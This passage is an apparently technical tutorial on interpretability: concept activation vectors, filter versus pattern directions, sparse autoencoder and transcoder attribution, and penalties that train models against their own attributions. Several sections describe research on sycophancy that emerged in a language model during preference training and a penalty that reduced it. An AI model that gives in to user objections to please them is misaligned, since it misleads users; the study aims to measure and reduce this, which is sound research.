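Second derivatives can give a better estimate of the effect of a given change in the activation, but a researcher still has to choose the change. For a neuron or an attention head, the network's design determines it. A concept such as "striped" usually has no dedicated neuron, so the researcher first has to find a direction in activation space that represents it. Two reasonable methods of finding this direction can lead to opposite conclusions about whether the network uses the concept.

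### Testing with concept activation vectors

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced a method for asking, for example, whether stripes matter to an image classifier's "zebra" score. They call it TCAV, for testing with concept activation vectors:

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures.
2. Run the network on both sets and store the activations at a chosen layer.
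3. Train a linear concept probe to tell the two sets apart. Its decision boundary is a flat surface in activation space. Take the unit vector $u$ perpendicular to that surface, pointing to the striped side.
4. For each picture of a zebra, compute the derivative of the "zebra" logit along this vector, $\nabla s(z)\cdot u$.
5. Report the share of zebra pictures for which the derivative is positive.

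Because the derivative depends on the readout, TCAV can find a concept unimportant even when a probe detects it perfectly.

Counting only signs avoids some of the errors described earlier. In the tanh example, the slope at $a = 2$ is far too small to predict the effect of removing the feature, but the count uses only its sign, which is positive. The count also ignores the size of the effect. A logit that rises by 0.001 per unit on every picture gets a score of 1, while one that rises by 10 on 60% of pictures and falls by 0.1 on the rest gets 0.6. Kim and colleagues note that a different measure could account for magnitude.

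Any two sets of pictures yield a direction, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore retrain the probe many times, typically 500, against different random pictures. They test whether the average score differs from 0.5, the value they expect when a direction has no consistent relation to the class. In GoogLeNet, an image classifier, a high score for the concept "dots" and the class "zebra" failed this test.

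With so many runs, the test is lenient. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the standard error of their average over 500 runs is at most about 0.022, and an average of 0.56 would count as significant. All the runs also use the same concept pictures. If the striped objects mostly stand on grass, the probe may learn to detect grass in every run, and the test won't reveal it.

To test TCAV where the right answer was approximately known, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written into each picture, varying how often the caption named the right class. They then removed the captions and measured accuracy, which should stay high if a network relies on the picture. For cabs, accuracy stayed high in all four networks, and the picture's TCAV score was high too. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less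 reliable, and so did the picture's TCAV score. In a separate experiment, 50 people looked at heatmaps for two of the networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more. They were right 52% of the time, about the same as guessing.

This standard is only approximate, because a network that can use either the picture or the caption would also stay accurate without captions. TCAV still seems able to detect large differences in what a network relies on. It also gave a plausible explanation for why a network that grades diabetic eye disease often graded mild cases as moderate. A type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade had a fairly high score for the mild grade.

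### The best detector and the direction of change

TCAV moves the activation along the direction that best separates two sets of examples, which may not be the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke et al., 2013) describes this problem for classifiers trained on brain recordings. Suppose one sensor records a brain signal plus the patient's heartbeat, and a second sensor records only the heartbeat. The best way to recover the signal is to subtract the second recording from the first, so the classifier has weights $(1, -1)$. The weights are equally large even though the second sensor contains none of the signal, so a surgeon who used them to locate the signal's source could operate in the wrong place.

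Haufe and colleagues call the classifier's weights a filter and the direction in which the signal appears in the data a pattern. Here the filter is $(1,-1)$ and the pattern is $(1,0)$. If the concept varies independently of everything else in the activation, and $\Sigma$ is the activation's covariance matrix, a least-squares probe finds

$$u \propto \Sigma^{-1} v,$$

where $v$ is the pattern. The two directions agree for every concept only if the activation varies equally in all directions, without correlations.

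For example, suppose adding a concept raises the first of two coordinates by 1 and leaves the second unchanged, so $v = (1, 0)$. Both coordinates have a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8 because other influences raise and lower them together. Then

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad u \propto \Sigma^{-1}v \propto (1, -0.8).$$

Subtracting 0.8 times the second coordinate cancels much of the shared variation. If half the examples contain the concept, the concept's presence has a correlation of 0.50 with the activation's position along the pattern and 0.83 with its position along the filter, so the filter detects the concept better.

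Now let the readout be $s = 0.8z_1 + z_2$. Adding the concept raises the score by 0.8, but the derivative along the filter is $0.8 - 0.8 = 0$. If the readout is instead $s = z_2$, adding the concept doesn't change the score, but the derivative along the filter, scaled to unit length, is −0.62.

Retraining the probe against new random examples wouldn't reveal either error. For the first readout, small differences between the probes would make the derivative positive in some runs and negative in others, so the average score would be near 0.5 and the test would show no effect. For the second, the derivative would be negative in nearly every run, so the test would show a significant effect that doesn't exist.

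Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) demonstrate this in *Navigating Neural Space*, using simulated data and a classifier built to ignore the concept. They rotate the variation unrelated to the concept and measure the classifier's sensitivity at each angle. Sensitivity along the pattern stays at zero, while sensitivity along the probe's vector changes with the angle.

### Estimating the pattern

Multiplying a filter by the covariance matrix converts it into a pattern. In the example, $\Sigma\,(1,-0.8) = (0.36, 0)$, which points along $v$. If each example either contains the concept or doesn't, one can also get the pattern without a probe by taking the difference of means, which is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it. It has no settings to tune and doesn't require inverting a large covariance matrix.

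Pahde and colleagues say another weakness of probes is that their direction depends on the scale of the coordinates. A coordinate with values a thousand times larger needs a weight a thousand times smaller to have the same influence on the probe's output. If that coordinate carries the concept, the probe's vector turns away from the coordinate's axis. Rescaling the coordinates beforehand reduces the problem, but Pahde and colleagues say this step is often left out.

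They compared the two directions in VGG16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers, on three datasets in which they could add or remove a concept, such as a timestamp pasted onto photographs of skin lesions. For each picture, the true direction was the difference between the activations with and without the concept. The difference of means was closer to the true direction in every layer on all three datasets, but the probe was better at telling pictures with the concept from pictures without it. The first result partly follows from how they defined the true direction, because a difference of means estimates very nearly the average of those paired differences. But an attribution should measure the effect of that same change in activations.

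A more independent test used drawings of birds from ten classes. Each class had one defining part, such as the wing or the beak, and all other parts were random. A network could classify the birds only by using the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should be far from 0.5. With the difference of means, the score was as far from 0.5 as possible in all three networks tested. With probes, it was that far only in ResNet18. In VGG16, noise across the probe's vector sometimes outweighed the wing, so wings appeared to have a negative effect on the class they define.

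Fel and colleagues compared the directions by their effect on a trained model. In their version of Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs, every training picture of a water bird had a water background and every land bird a land background. They kept the encoder fixed and trained a readout with a penalty on its use of the background, measured by gradient times activation along a background direction. (The next section covers such penalties.) Accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was about 90% with the difference of means and about 80% with the vector of a logistic probe trained on the same pictures. The comparison is more informative than the absolute accuracies, since they elsewhere report more than 94% for the same penalty with a fixed encoder.

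They also tested directions between and beyond these two. For a unit vector $q$, let $R^2(q)$ be the squared correlation between the concept and the activation's position along $q$, and let $V(q)$ be the variance of that position. They choose $q$ to maximise

$$R^2(q)\,V(q)^{\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0$, only detection counts, and the result is the least-squares probe. At $\gamma = 1$, the result is the difference of means. As $\gamma$ grows, the result approaches the direction of greatest activation variance, regardless of the concept. In the two-coordinate example, the pattern has $R^2 = 0.25$ and $V = 1$, and the filter has $R^2 = 0.69$ and $V = 0.22$, so the filter scores higher at $\gamma = 0$ and the pattern scores higher at $\gamma = 1$.

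On Waterbirds, accuracy was only 61% to 63% at $\gamma = 0$. It rose with $\gamma$, levelled off between 1 and 2, and fell at higher values. With a nonlinear readout, accuracy at $\gamma = 1.5$ was about 1.5 percentage points higher than with the difference of means. With a linear readout, it was no higher. The difference of means is therefore not the only reasonable choice, but a direction chosen only to detect the background was a poor guide to how the readout used the background.

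### Controlling for other concepts

The difference of means contains everything that differs on average between the two groups. Suppose a second concept moves the activation along $(0,1)$ and is present in 80% of the examples with the first concept but only 30% of those without it. The difference of means is then $(1, 0.5)$ instead of $(1, 0)$. A readout that uses only the second coordinate has a derivative of 0.5 along $(1, 0.5)$, so it appears to use the first concept when it doesn't.

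Matched pairs avoid this problem. Fel and colleagues estimated the background direction from 64 birds, each placed on both backgrounds, so both groups contained the same kinds of bird. TCAV usually uses random pictures for comparison, which don't provide this control.

The choice of examples matters for language models too. Fel and colleagues wanted a direction for sycophancy, measured by how often a model changed its answer after the user objected. They compared three differences of means. The first used replies that contained only the letter of an answer, and the second used replies with an added sentence of agreement or disagreement. The third compared the model's activations before and after a stage of training. When they added multiples of each direction to the activation, the second direction gave the most control over the rate, moving it anywhere between 90% and 0%. A random direction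 lowered it only to 43%. Adding multiples of a direction in this way is a useful check on any concept direction, because it shows whether moving along the direction changes the behaviour.

A probe is still the better choice for deciding whether an input contains a concept. Pahde and colleagues give the example of concept bottleneck models, which reduce an activation to a list of concept scores and train a linear classifier on them. The classifier needs scores that separate the examples well, and it can compensate for vectors that point in the wrong direction.

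### Latents of a sparse autoencoder

TCAV can test only concepts that someone has thought of. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its directions from the activations themselves. It computes latent $i$ from the activation with an encoder vector $e_i$ and writes it back with a decoder vector $d_i$:

$$f_i = \max(0,\ e_i\cdot z + c_i), \qquad z = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i + \epsilon.$$

Here $c_i$ and $b$ are constants, and $\epsilon$ is the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the autoencoder fails to reproduce.

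As Fel and colleagues point out, the encoder vector is a filter and the decoder vector is a pattern. The two can differ considerably when latents tend to be active together. Training can turn the encoder vector away from a related latent to keep both from firing, while the decoder vector stays where it was. Attribution should therefore use the decoder vector. If we raise $f_i$ by one unit and keep the other latents and the error fixed, the activation moves by $d_i$, so the chain rule gives

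$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial f_i} = \nabla_z s \cdot d_i.$$

One backward pass to the activation and then one multiplication by the matrix of decoder vectors give this derivative for every latent. Attribution patching multiplies each derivative by the change in its latent between two inputs, $f_i' - f_i$.

In the small readout from the first section, the score at $z = (2,1)$ is 11 and the gradient is $(2, 7)$. Suppose an autoencoder with $b = 0$ has two active latents, both equal to 1, with decoder vectors $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$. Its reconstruction is $(1.6, 0.8)$, which leaves an error of $(0.4, 0.2)$. Gradient times activation gives 2 for the first latent, 6.8 for the second and 2.2 for the error, adding up to 11. A fifth of the score therefore comes from a part of the activation that no latent describes. Running the readout on the reconstruction alone would lower the score to 8.8 before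 any patching.

The error can contain features too rare for the autoencoder to have learned, or features that can't be written as a sum of a few fixed directions. Penalties that push latents towards zero also tend to make the active ones too small, so some of the error may come from features the autoencoder did learn. A large attribution to the error is a warning that the list of important latents is incomplete.

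The latents can be the wrong units even when the error is small. Barez and colleagues list duplicate latents among the known failures of sparse autoencoders, along with latents that change when the autoencoder is retrained from a different random start. If two latents have the same decoder vector and each carries half of a feature, each gets half the attribution, and both may fall below a cutoff that the whole feature would pass. Gradient estimates for latents were almost exact in Zhang and Wang's test, so the choice of latents can be a more serious problem than curvature.

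Latents can also help find a concept direction without labels. Fel and colleagues looked for cues that a chest X-ray classifier might use in place of signs of a collapsed lung. The obvious candidate was the drain that doctors insert to treat it. From an autoencoder with 12,288 latents, they took the 120 that best separated the two diagnoses and asked a language model to score how likely each was to mark an irrelevant cue. Using a prompt that never mentioned drains, they selected 38 latents. They then compared X-rays on which these latents were strong with X-rays on which they were weak, which gave a main direction and seven others. When the direction they had computed from labelled drains was projected onto the space spanned by these eight, it kept 98% of its length. With eight random directions in the same 768-dimensional space, it would typically keep about 10%.

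### Sparse feature circuits

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, extended attribution patching from one layer's latents to a whole language model. They used separate autoencoders for the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream at each layer. (An MLP is the block of neurons that follows the attention heads in each layer of a transformer.) A circuit can include any of the latents, as well as each autoencoder's reconstruction error.

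The method estimates the effect of every latent with the formula above, or with integrated gradients when a single gradient is too inaccurate. It estimates the effect of the error at each place as $\nabla_z s\cdot(\epsilon' - \epsilon)$. Within one activation, these estimates add up to the activation's ordinary attribution-patching estimate. The latents and errors with the largest effects form the circuit.

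An edge from latent $i$ to a later latent $j$ gets the product of three factors:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial f_j}\cdot \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial f_i}\cdot (f_i' - f_i).$$

The last two factors estimate how much the change in latent $i$ alters latent $j$ by the direct route, and the first converts that into a change in the score. The middle factor requires a derivative through the later autoencoder's encoder. This derivative is zero if latent $j$ is inactive, so the estimate misses cases where patching latent $i$ would switch latent $j$ on.

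Keeping the errors as parts of the circuit preserves the model's original computation but leaves some of the circuit unexplained. If errors account for most of the effect, the circuit shows at which layers and positions the computation happens but not which features it uses. Neurons have no reconstruction error because the model itself computes them. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* argues that circuits made of neurons can also be small. But a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

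### Transcoders and attribution graphs

Attributions in a sparse feature circuit are approximate because the gradient still passes through the original MLPs, which are nonlinear. A transcoder replaces the MLP. It resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input. Each latent therefore reads from the residual stream with its encoder vector and adds to it with its decoder vector.

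Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use transcoders to draw attribution graphs, which show how latents affect one another and the output on one prompt. Their transcoders span several layers, so a latent can contribute to the outputs of its own layer's MLP and of all later ones. The construction has four steps:

1. Run the original model on the prompt and record the attention weights, the normalisation factors and the output of every MLP.
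2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoders, and add the difference between each MLP's recorded output and its replacement as a constant.
3. Freeze the attention weights and normalisation factors at their recorded values.
4. Calculate how much every active latent, error and input token adds to the input of each later latent and to the output logits.

After the third step, nothing curved remains between one latent's output and another's input. The direct route consists of additions, fixed attention weights and fixed rescaling. If latent $i$ has the value $f_i$, its contribution to the input of latent $j$ is

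$$f_i \times (e_j \cdot M_{ij}\, d_i),$$

where $M_{ij}$ is the fixed matrix that carries the decoder vector from the earlier latent to the later one. For a latent that writes to several layers, one adds up the contributions from each. All the contributions to a latent, plus a constant, add up exactly to its input.

This linearity does not extend past the latent's own threshold. Suppose latent $i$ contributes 0.8 to the input of latent $j$ and everything else contributes −0.3, so the input is 0.5 and latent $j$ is active. Removing latent $i$ lowers the input by exactly 0.8, to −0.3, but with a ReLU the output falls only from 0.5 to 0. Effects that pass through several latents therefore need not be linear.

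### What the exactness guarantees

With its errors and frozen values, the replacement model gives the same output as the original on the prompt being studied, and the contributions in the graph add up. Both would be true even if the transcoders had random weights, because the errors would make up the whole difference between their outputs and the MLPs', so neither is evidence that the transcoders are good. The size of the errors is more informative, because it shows how much of the computation the latents account for.

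Even a transcoder with no error can attribute an output to the wrong input. Suppose an MLP outputs the value of its first input, $z_1$, and that $z_1$ and $z_2$ are equal throughout the training data. A transcoder that reads $z_2$ would match the MLP perfectly on that data, and the graph would trace the output back to $z_2$. Patching $z_1$ in the original model would change the output, but the graph would show no such effect.

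A graph with frozen attention leaves out any effect of a patch on the attention weights, so it can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position. Frozen normalisation leads to wrong predictions when a change alters the length of the residual stream vector, as in the earlier example of doubling an activation. The graph also treats the errors as constants, but in the original model they can change when an earlier feature changes.

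A graph is therefore a hypothesis about the original model, and testing it requires intervening on that model. One can add or subtract a latent's decoder vector in the residual stream, let attention, normalisation and the MLPs respond, and check whether later latents and the output change as the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues run tests of this kind. Agreement supports the paths that the intervention affects, for changes of about the size tested. In the example with equal inputs, changing both inputs together would give the predicted result, so the mistake would appear only if the intervention changed them by different amounts.

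## Training a model against its own attributions

Adding a feature's attribution to the training loss discourages the network from relying on that feature. This helps when a good solution and a bad one fit the training data equally well. For example, if every water bird in the training photographs appears on water, a classifier can fit all the labels using only the background.

The aim is a readout that does not depend on the concept, even if the activation still encodes it. Fel and colleagues at Goodfire give the example of a model that screens job applications. The model may represent an applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on gender.

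### The penalised loss

Let $\theta$ be the network's weights, and let $\phi = \nabla_z s\cdot v$ be the derivative of the score along a concept direction $v$. This should be the direction in which the activation moves when the concept changes, not the one that best detects it. The training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}(\theta) + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}\big[\phi^2\big],$$

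where the average runs over training examples and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Because of the square, positive and negative effects both count as reliance.

Training needs the derivative of this loss with respect to every weight. For the penalty on one example, the chain rule gives

$$\frac{\partial \phi^2}{\partial \theta_j} = 2\phi \sum_i v_i\, \frac{\partial^2 s}{\partial \theta_j\, \partial z_i}.$$

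Each term in the sum differentiates the score twice, once with respect to the activation and once with respect to a weight. These are mixed second derivatives, and there is one for every pair of a weight and an activation coordinate. As with Hessian-vector products, software never has to write them all out:

1. Run the network forward to get the activation, the score and the task loss.
2. Run backwards from the score to the activation, and keep a record of the operations.
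3. Take the dot product of the resulting gradient with $v$, square it, multiply by $\lambda$ and add it to the task loss.
4. Run backwards from this total to the weights.

Fel and colleagues point out that a forward pass can replace the first backward pass. The forward pass computes $\phi$ by carrying the derivative along $v$ from layer to layer, and one ordinary backward pass then completes the calculation.

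If the readout is affine, with weights $w$, and the activations are fixed, the penalty is proportional to $(w\cdot v)^2$. Suppose some readout reaches the lowest possible task loss with $w \cdot v = 0$. Its penalty is zero, so no other readout can have a lower total loss. Fel and colleagues prove that in this case any positive $\lambda$ leads to a readout that performs the task equally well and ignores the concept. If the concept improves predictions on the training data beyond what the other features allow, no such readout exists, and $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between fitting the data and ignoring the concept.

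### Double backpropagation and "right for the right reasons"

Differentiating through a gradient during training goes back to Drucker and Le Cun (1992), in *Improving generalization performance using double backpropagation*. They wanted small changes in an input to leave the output unchanged, so that a network would do better on new data. They added a term to the training error that depends on the Jacobian. This term is usually the squared length of the gradient of the error with respect to the input, and it penalises sensitivity to all input features alike.

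Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, penalised only the features that a person had marked as irrelevant. Their mask $A$ has the entry $A_{nd} = 1$ if feature $d$ should not matter for example $n$, and 0 otherwise. With $p_{nk}$ for the predicted probability of class $k$, the penalty is

$$\lambda \sum_n \sum_d \Big(A_{nd}\, \frac{\partial}{\partial x_{nd}} \sum_k \log p_{nk}\Big)^2.$$

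The method shrinks the gradients of irrelevant features instead of enlarging those of relevant ones, because a relevant feature can have a small gradient when an example lies far from the decision boundary, and nobody knows in advance how large its gradient should be.

In one of their tests, Ross and colleagues used handwritten digits with a grey patch in a randomly chosen corner. The patch's shade revealed the digit in the training pictures but was random in the test pictures. A network trained without the gradient penalty got 99.6% of the training pictures right but only 55% of the test pictures. The same kind of network got 96% of the test digits right when the pictures had no patches in training or testing. They report that penalising the gradient on the patches overcame the problem.

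In another test, a network could separate the classes equally well by checking whether the four corner pixels all matched or whether three pixels in the top row all differed. Networks trained normally used the corner rule every time, but networks trained with a penalty on attribution to the corners used the top row. The penalty required masks marking the corners in about 5% of the pictures, or in only 50 pictures if every training batch included some of them.

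When nobody knows which features a network should not rely on, Ross and colleagues train a series of networks, penalizing each for large gradients on the features that had the largest gradients in earlier networks. An expert then chooses among the accurate networks.

### Penalising the gradient of the loss

Differentiating the training loss instead of the score creates a problem once the network fits its data. With a squared error $\ell = \tfrac12(s-y)^2$, where $y$ is the correct value, the derivative along the concept direction is

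$$\nabla_z \ell \cdot v = (s-y)\,(\nabla_z s\cdot v).$$

If the network fits an example exactly, the first factor is zero, so the penalty is zero no matter how strongly the score depends on the concept. A bird classifier that uses only the background would have no penalty if it fitted every training picture exactly. Training can also lower such a penalty just by fitting the data better.

Fel and colleagues make this argument for a linear readout and apply it to the penalty of Ross and colleagues. The argument fits the usual form of double backpropagation better, because the penalty formula above differentiates the summed log-probabilities of all classes and does not include the correct label.

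The difference is large for a confident classifier. With two classes, a logit of 5 in favour of the correct one gives it a probability of 0.993. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the logit is then −0.007, so a penalty on the loss gradient has almost no effect. The derivative of the summed log-probabilities is −0.987, but it is zero at a logit of 0, so a penalty on it is weakest when the two classes are equally likely. Penalising the gradient of the logit itself avoids both problems.

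### From pixels to internal features

A mask works only if the unwanted cue occupies a region that someone has marked in each picture, so it can't handle a change in overall brightness. Dreyer, Pahde and colleagues (2023), in *From Hope to Safety*, therefore replaced the mask with a direction in activation space, which gives the penalty $\phi^2$ defined above. Estimating the direction requires only a label for each picture indicating whether the cue is present. They froze every layer up to the chosen one, so that the direction stayed valid, and trained the remaining layers for ten more passes through the data.

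The experiments included cues found in a particular part of the picture, such as timestamps on photographs and shirt collars in a dataset where people with collars were rarely blond. They also included cues with no particular location, such as brighter hand X-rays and a message hidden in the least significant bits of skin-lesion pictures. In heatmaps, the pixel penalty appeared to reduce reliance on timestamps and collars, but it tended to fail on brightness and the hidden message, where the attribution moved to arbitrary parts of the picture. The penalty on the internal direction was the most reliable overall. Heatmaps are an imperfect test because they are attributions too, and a feature can affect a network's output even when its attribution is small.

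When a model has several classes, one has to choose which score to differentiate. Suppose moving along $v$ raises one logit by 3 and lowers another by 3. The sum of the logits does not change, so a penalty on the squared derivative of that sum along $v$ would be zero. Dreyer and colleagues multiply each logit by +1 or −1 at random before summing, and the penalty then averages $3^2 + 3^2 = 18$. They can also penalise the gradient of a single class's logit, which leaves the concept available for classes where it is harmless.

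Earlier methods changed the activations instead of penalising a gradient. One of them sets the value along $v$ to the average for pictures with the cue in every activation, then trains the later layers on the results. An affine readout can absorb this constant into its bias, so this training doesn't push the readout's weight along $v$ towards zero, whereas a gradient penalty acts on that weight directly. If the value varies again after training, the readout may still respond to it.

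Attribution losses can also encourage a network to use particular features. *Privileged Attribution Constrained Deep Networks for Facial Expression Recognition* (Bonnard, Dapogny and colleagues, 2022) rewarded a network when the attributions to an intermediate layer matched a heatmap of 68 facial landmarks, such as points around the eyes and mouth. Accuracy rose from 85.4% to 86.46% with the plain gradient and to 86.82% with gradient times activation. Both runs applied the loss to the average over half of the layer's channels. Requiring every channel to match the heatmap gave no improvement, and the loss worked better in later layers. The gains are small, but they show that the choice of attribution can affect the trained network.

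### A ReLU readout

A readout with two weights shows which parts of the network the penalty changes. Let

$$s = w_2 \max(0,\, w_1 z), \qquad w_1 = 0.5,\quad w_2 = 2,\quad z = 1.$$

The unit is active, so the derivative of the score with respect to $z$ is $\phi = w_1w_2 = 1$. Half its square is $\tfrac12 (w_1w_2)^2$, which has these derivatives:

- With respect to $w_1$, it is $\phi\, w_2 = 2$.
- With respect to $w_2$, it is $\phi\, w_1 = 0.5$.
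- With respect to $z$, it is 0, because $z$ does not appear in $w_1w_2$.

One step of gradient descent on the penalty with step size 0.1 changes $w_1$ to 0.3 and $w_2$ to 1.95, which lowers the attribution to 0.585. The activation receives no gradient, so the penalty doesn't train the encoder that produced it. A bias inside the ReLU would receive no gradient either. Fel and colleagues show that both results hold for ReLU readouts of any depth, except at the points where a unit switches on or off.

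Multiplying $\phi$ by the activation gives $\phi z = w_1w_2z$, which is also 1 here. Half its square has the same derivatives with respect to the two weights, but its derivative with respect to $z$ is $w_1w_2 = 1$. The penalty's gradient therefore reaches the encoder, and training can reduce the penalty either by making the readout stop using the concept or by making the encoder produce activations with less of it. To keep the concept in the activation, one can treat the factor $z$ as a constant during the backward pass, which makes the derivative with respect to $z$ zero again.

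In networks with smooth activation functions, the plain gradient penalty does reach the encoder, but can push it in an unhelpful direction. In the tanh example, the slope at $a = 2$ is 0.071, so the squared gradient is only 0.005, even though removing the feature changes the score by 0.964. The slope falls as $a$ rises, so gradient descent on the penalty increases $a$ and moves it further into the flat part of the curve. This reduces the penalty but slightly increases the effect of removing the feature.

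### Penalties that perturb the feature

One can instead change the feature, run the readout again and penalise the squared change in the score. This is activation patching inside the training loss. It takes one extra forward pass through the readout and an ordinary backward pass, with no second derivatives. Fel and colleagues test several versions, which differ in the change they make:

- The noise penalty adds a random amount $\xi$ along $v$, with an average of 0 and a variance of $\sigma^2$.
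- The shuffle penalty replaces the activation's value along $v$ with its value on another training example.
- The deletion penalty sets the value along $v$ to zero.

For small noise, the first-order estimate gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(s(z+\xi v)-s(z))^2\big] \approx \sigma^2\,(\nabla_z s\cdot v)^2,$$

so the noise penalty is close to the gradient penalty multiplied by $\sigma^2$. In the ReLU readout, a small amount of noise changes the score by $w_1w_2\xi$, which again does not depend on $z$. So the noise penalty does not reach the encoder here either.

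A penalty on the effect of shuffling a feature between examples can change the feature itself. Suppose the feature is $z = 1$ in one example and $z' = 3$ in another. Replacing 1 with 3 raises the score from 1 to 3, a change of 2. If the penalty is half the square of this change, its derivative is −2 with respect to $z$ and +2 with respect to $z'$. Gradient descent therefore raises $z$ and lowers $z'$, so training can lower the penalty by making the feature more similar across examples.

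Large perturbations can also detect reliance that a gradient misses. In the tanh example, deleting the feature changes the output by 0.964, which gives a squared penalty of 0.93, while the squared gradient is only 0.005.

### Birds and chest X-rays

Fel and colleagues compared these penalties on their version of Waterbirds, where every training picture's background matches its class. They trained every layer of DINOv2, a pretrained image model, on 2,066 birds and tested it on 256 new ones, each shown on both backgrounds. Training can change how a network encodes a concept, so they re-estimated the background direction every 100 steps.

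With ordinary training, accuracy on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background was 51.6%. With penalties at the last layer, it was between 93% and 97.7%, averaged over three runs. This is good evidence that the networks had stopped depending on the background, because the test changed the background and did not use a gradient. The method still needed information that the training set lacked, namely the matched pairs of pictures that gave the background direction. These pairs needed no class labels.

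The penalties reached this accuracy in different ways. With the gradient and noise penalties, the original background direction still detected the background almost perfectly after training. With the gradient times activation penalty, pictures of the same kind of bird on land and on water ended up with nearly the same activation. This agrees with the ReLU example, where multiplying by the activation lets the encoder lower the penalty directly.

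At block 9, an intermediate layer, shuffling did best (93.8%) and gradient times activation did worst among the penalties (85.9%). A plausible reason is that several nonlinear layers follow block 9, so a gradient at one point predicts the effect of changing the background less accurately. Shuffling measures that effect directly, using values that occur in real pictures. The comparison covers only one model and one dataset, so it does not establish this explanation.

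The X-ray classifier from the previous section had a frozen encoder and a linear readout. Fel and colleagues trained it on 576 patients with both a collapsed lung and a drain and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the diagnosis perfectly. The test set had 25 patients for each of the four combinations of collapsed lung and drain, present or absent. The classifier scored 33.3% on its worst combination after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on data balanced across the four. Penalties along a direction derived from labelled drains closed most of this gap. Some penalties on several of the autoencoder-based directions at once matched or exceeded the score from balanced data.

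That result is less impressive than the one on Waterbirds. Even the balanced classifier was right only a little more than half the time on its worst combination, so removing the shortcut did not make it a good detector of collapsed lungs. With 25 patients per combination, a single patient changes the accuracy by 4 percentage points, so small differences between methods are unreliable. Fel and colleagues chose their settings by worst-group accuracy on 100 other patients, again 25 per combination, so they needed the drain labels to tune the method, though not to find the directions.

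A penalty can also apply only when a chosen autoencoder latent is active. Fel and colleagues used such a penalty to train a classifier to recognise golf balls by the tee when one is visible and by the ball otherwise. On pictures with a tee, covering the tee lowered the golf-ball logit by about 27%, and covering the ball by about 7%. On pictures without a tee, the classifier behaved like one trained to rely on the ball.

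### Sycophancy in preference training

In the language-model experiment, Fel and colleagues studied sycophancy, again measured by changed answers, that emerged during direct preference optimisation (DPO). This training stage teaches a model to favour the better reply in each pair. They trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 124,942 pairs. The preferred replies came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B.

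DPO made OLMo 3 more sycophantic, but the cause was hard to find in the data. A language model judge labelled fewer than 1% of the examples as sycophantic, and more of those were rejected replies than preferred ones. Removing 30,000 pairs selected with a sycophancy direction had only a small effect. Fel and colleagues cite earlier evidence that Qwen3-32B is more than ten times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B. The suspected explanation is that DPO teaches the overall differences between the two Qwen models, including ones that aren't visible in any single pair.

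The penalty used the preference margin, the amount by which the model favours the preferred reply, as the score. It applied gradient times activation along the sycophancy direction after layer 17 of 32. The trained model was about as sycophantic as before DPO and kept nearly all of DPO's improvement on six benchmarks. Filtering the data and changing the rewards gave a worse trade-off, similar to lowering the learning rate. The penalty also worked on models with 13 and 32 billion parameters, with values of $\lambda$ between 0.1 and 1.

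Both the direction and the test used multiple-choice questions followed by an objection, so the result does not show that the penalty would reduce other kinds of flattery.

Fel and colleagues copied weights from the penalised model into the one trained with ordinary DPO to find where the penalty had changed the model. Copying five consecutive layers that ended at or just after the penalised layer reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, while copying any single later layer reproduced none. The penalty therefore seems to have worked mainly by changing the encoder. But it did not remove the concept, because a newly trained probe could still distinguish replies in which the model gave in from those in which it held firm.

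The noise and shuffle penalties failed on this task, although shuffling had worked best at the intermediate layer of the vision model. Fel and colleagues suspect that these methods need examples of the behaviour in the training data. This makes sense for shuffling, because swapping values between replies hardly changes the score if nearly all replies have the same value along the sycophancy direction. Gradient times activation depends on the value itself, so it can be large even if the value is the same in every reply.

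This explanation does not apply to the noise penalty, because the experimenter chooses the size of the noise. Fel and colleagues also suggest that gradient times activation influenced the direction of the weight updates more strongly, but they did not test either explanation separately. The two experiments differ in model, layer, task and type of score, so they do not show which penalty would work best on a new problem. Perturbation penalties are easier to try first because they avoid second derivatives, which can make training slower and less stable.

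## Numerical and computational costs of differentiating twice

Training with a loss that depends on a gradient requires differentiating that gradient. This second derivative can be zero, very large or badly rounded even when the gradient is accurate. Computing it takes extra memory and time, and some of the fastest attention software can't compute it. Some remedies change the derivative, while others only reduce the memory or time needed to compute it.

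### ReLU and softplus

A ReLU has a slope of 0 below zero and 1 above it, so its second derivative is zero on both sides. At zero, the slope jumps and the second derivative doesn't exist. Software assigns a slope there by convention, usually 0, and returns a second derivative of zero everywhere without giving a warning.

As the two-weight example showed, a gradient penalty can still train the weights of a ReLU readout, but not a bias inside the ReLU, so it gives no information about which units should be on. If the readout is $\max(0, z+b)$ and $z+b = 0.5$, lowering $b$ by more than 0.5 would switch the unit off and reduce the attribution to $z$ from 1 to 0, but the penalty never moves $b$.

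Softplus replaces the kink with a smooth bend:

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\big(1+e^{\beta x}\big), \qquad f'(x) = \sigma(\beta x), \qquad f''(x) = \beta\,\sigma(\beta x)\big(1-\sigma(\beta x)\big),$$

where $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. The second derivative peaks at $x=0$ with a value of $\beta/4$. A larger $\beta$ brings softplus closer to ReLU but makes the peak taller and narrower:

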